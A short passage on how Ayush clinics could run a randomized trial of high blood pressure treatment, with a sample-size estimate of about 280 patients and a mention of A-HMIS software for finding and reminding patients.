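Ayush clinics could do something similar for high blood pressure, with patients' consent and standard drugs for anyone who needed them. A trial would need about 280 patients to detect a 5 mmHg difference between two treatments, if readings had a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. That is more than half the total in the ten trials Deshmukh and colleagues pooled, but fewer than one patient for every 40 centres using A-HMIS. Software could find eligible patients and remind them to return. The clinics would still have to assign the treatments at random and measure everyone's blood pressure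 at the end.
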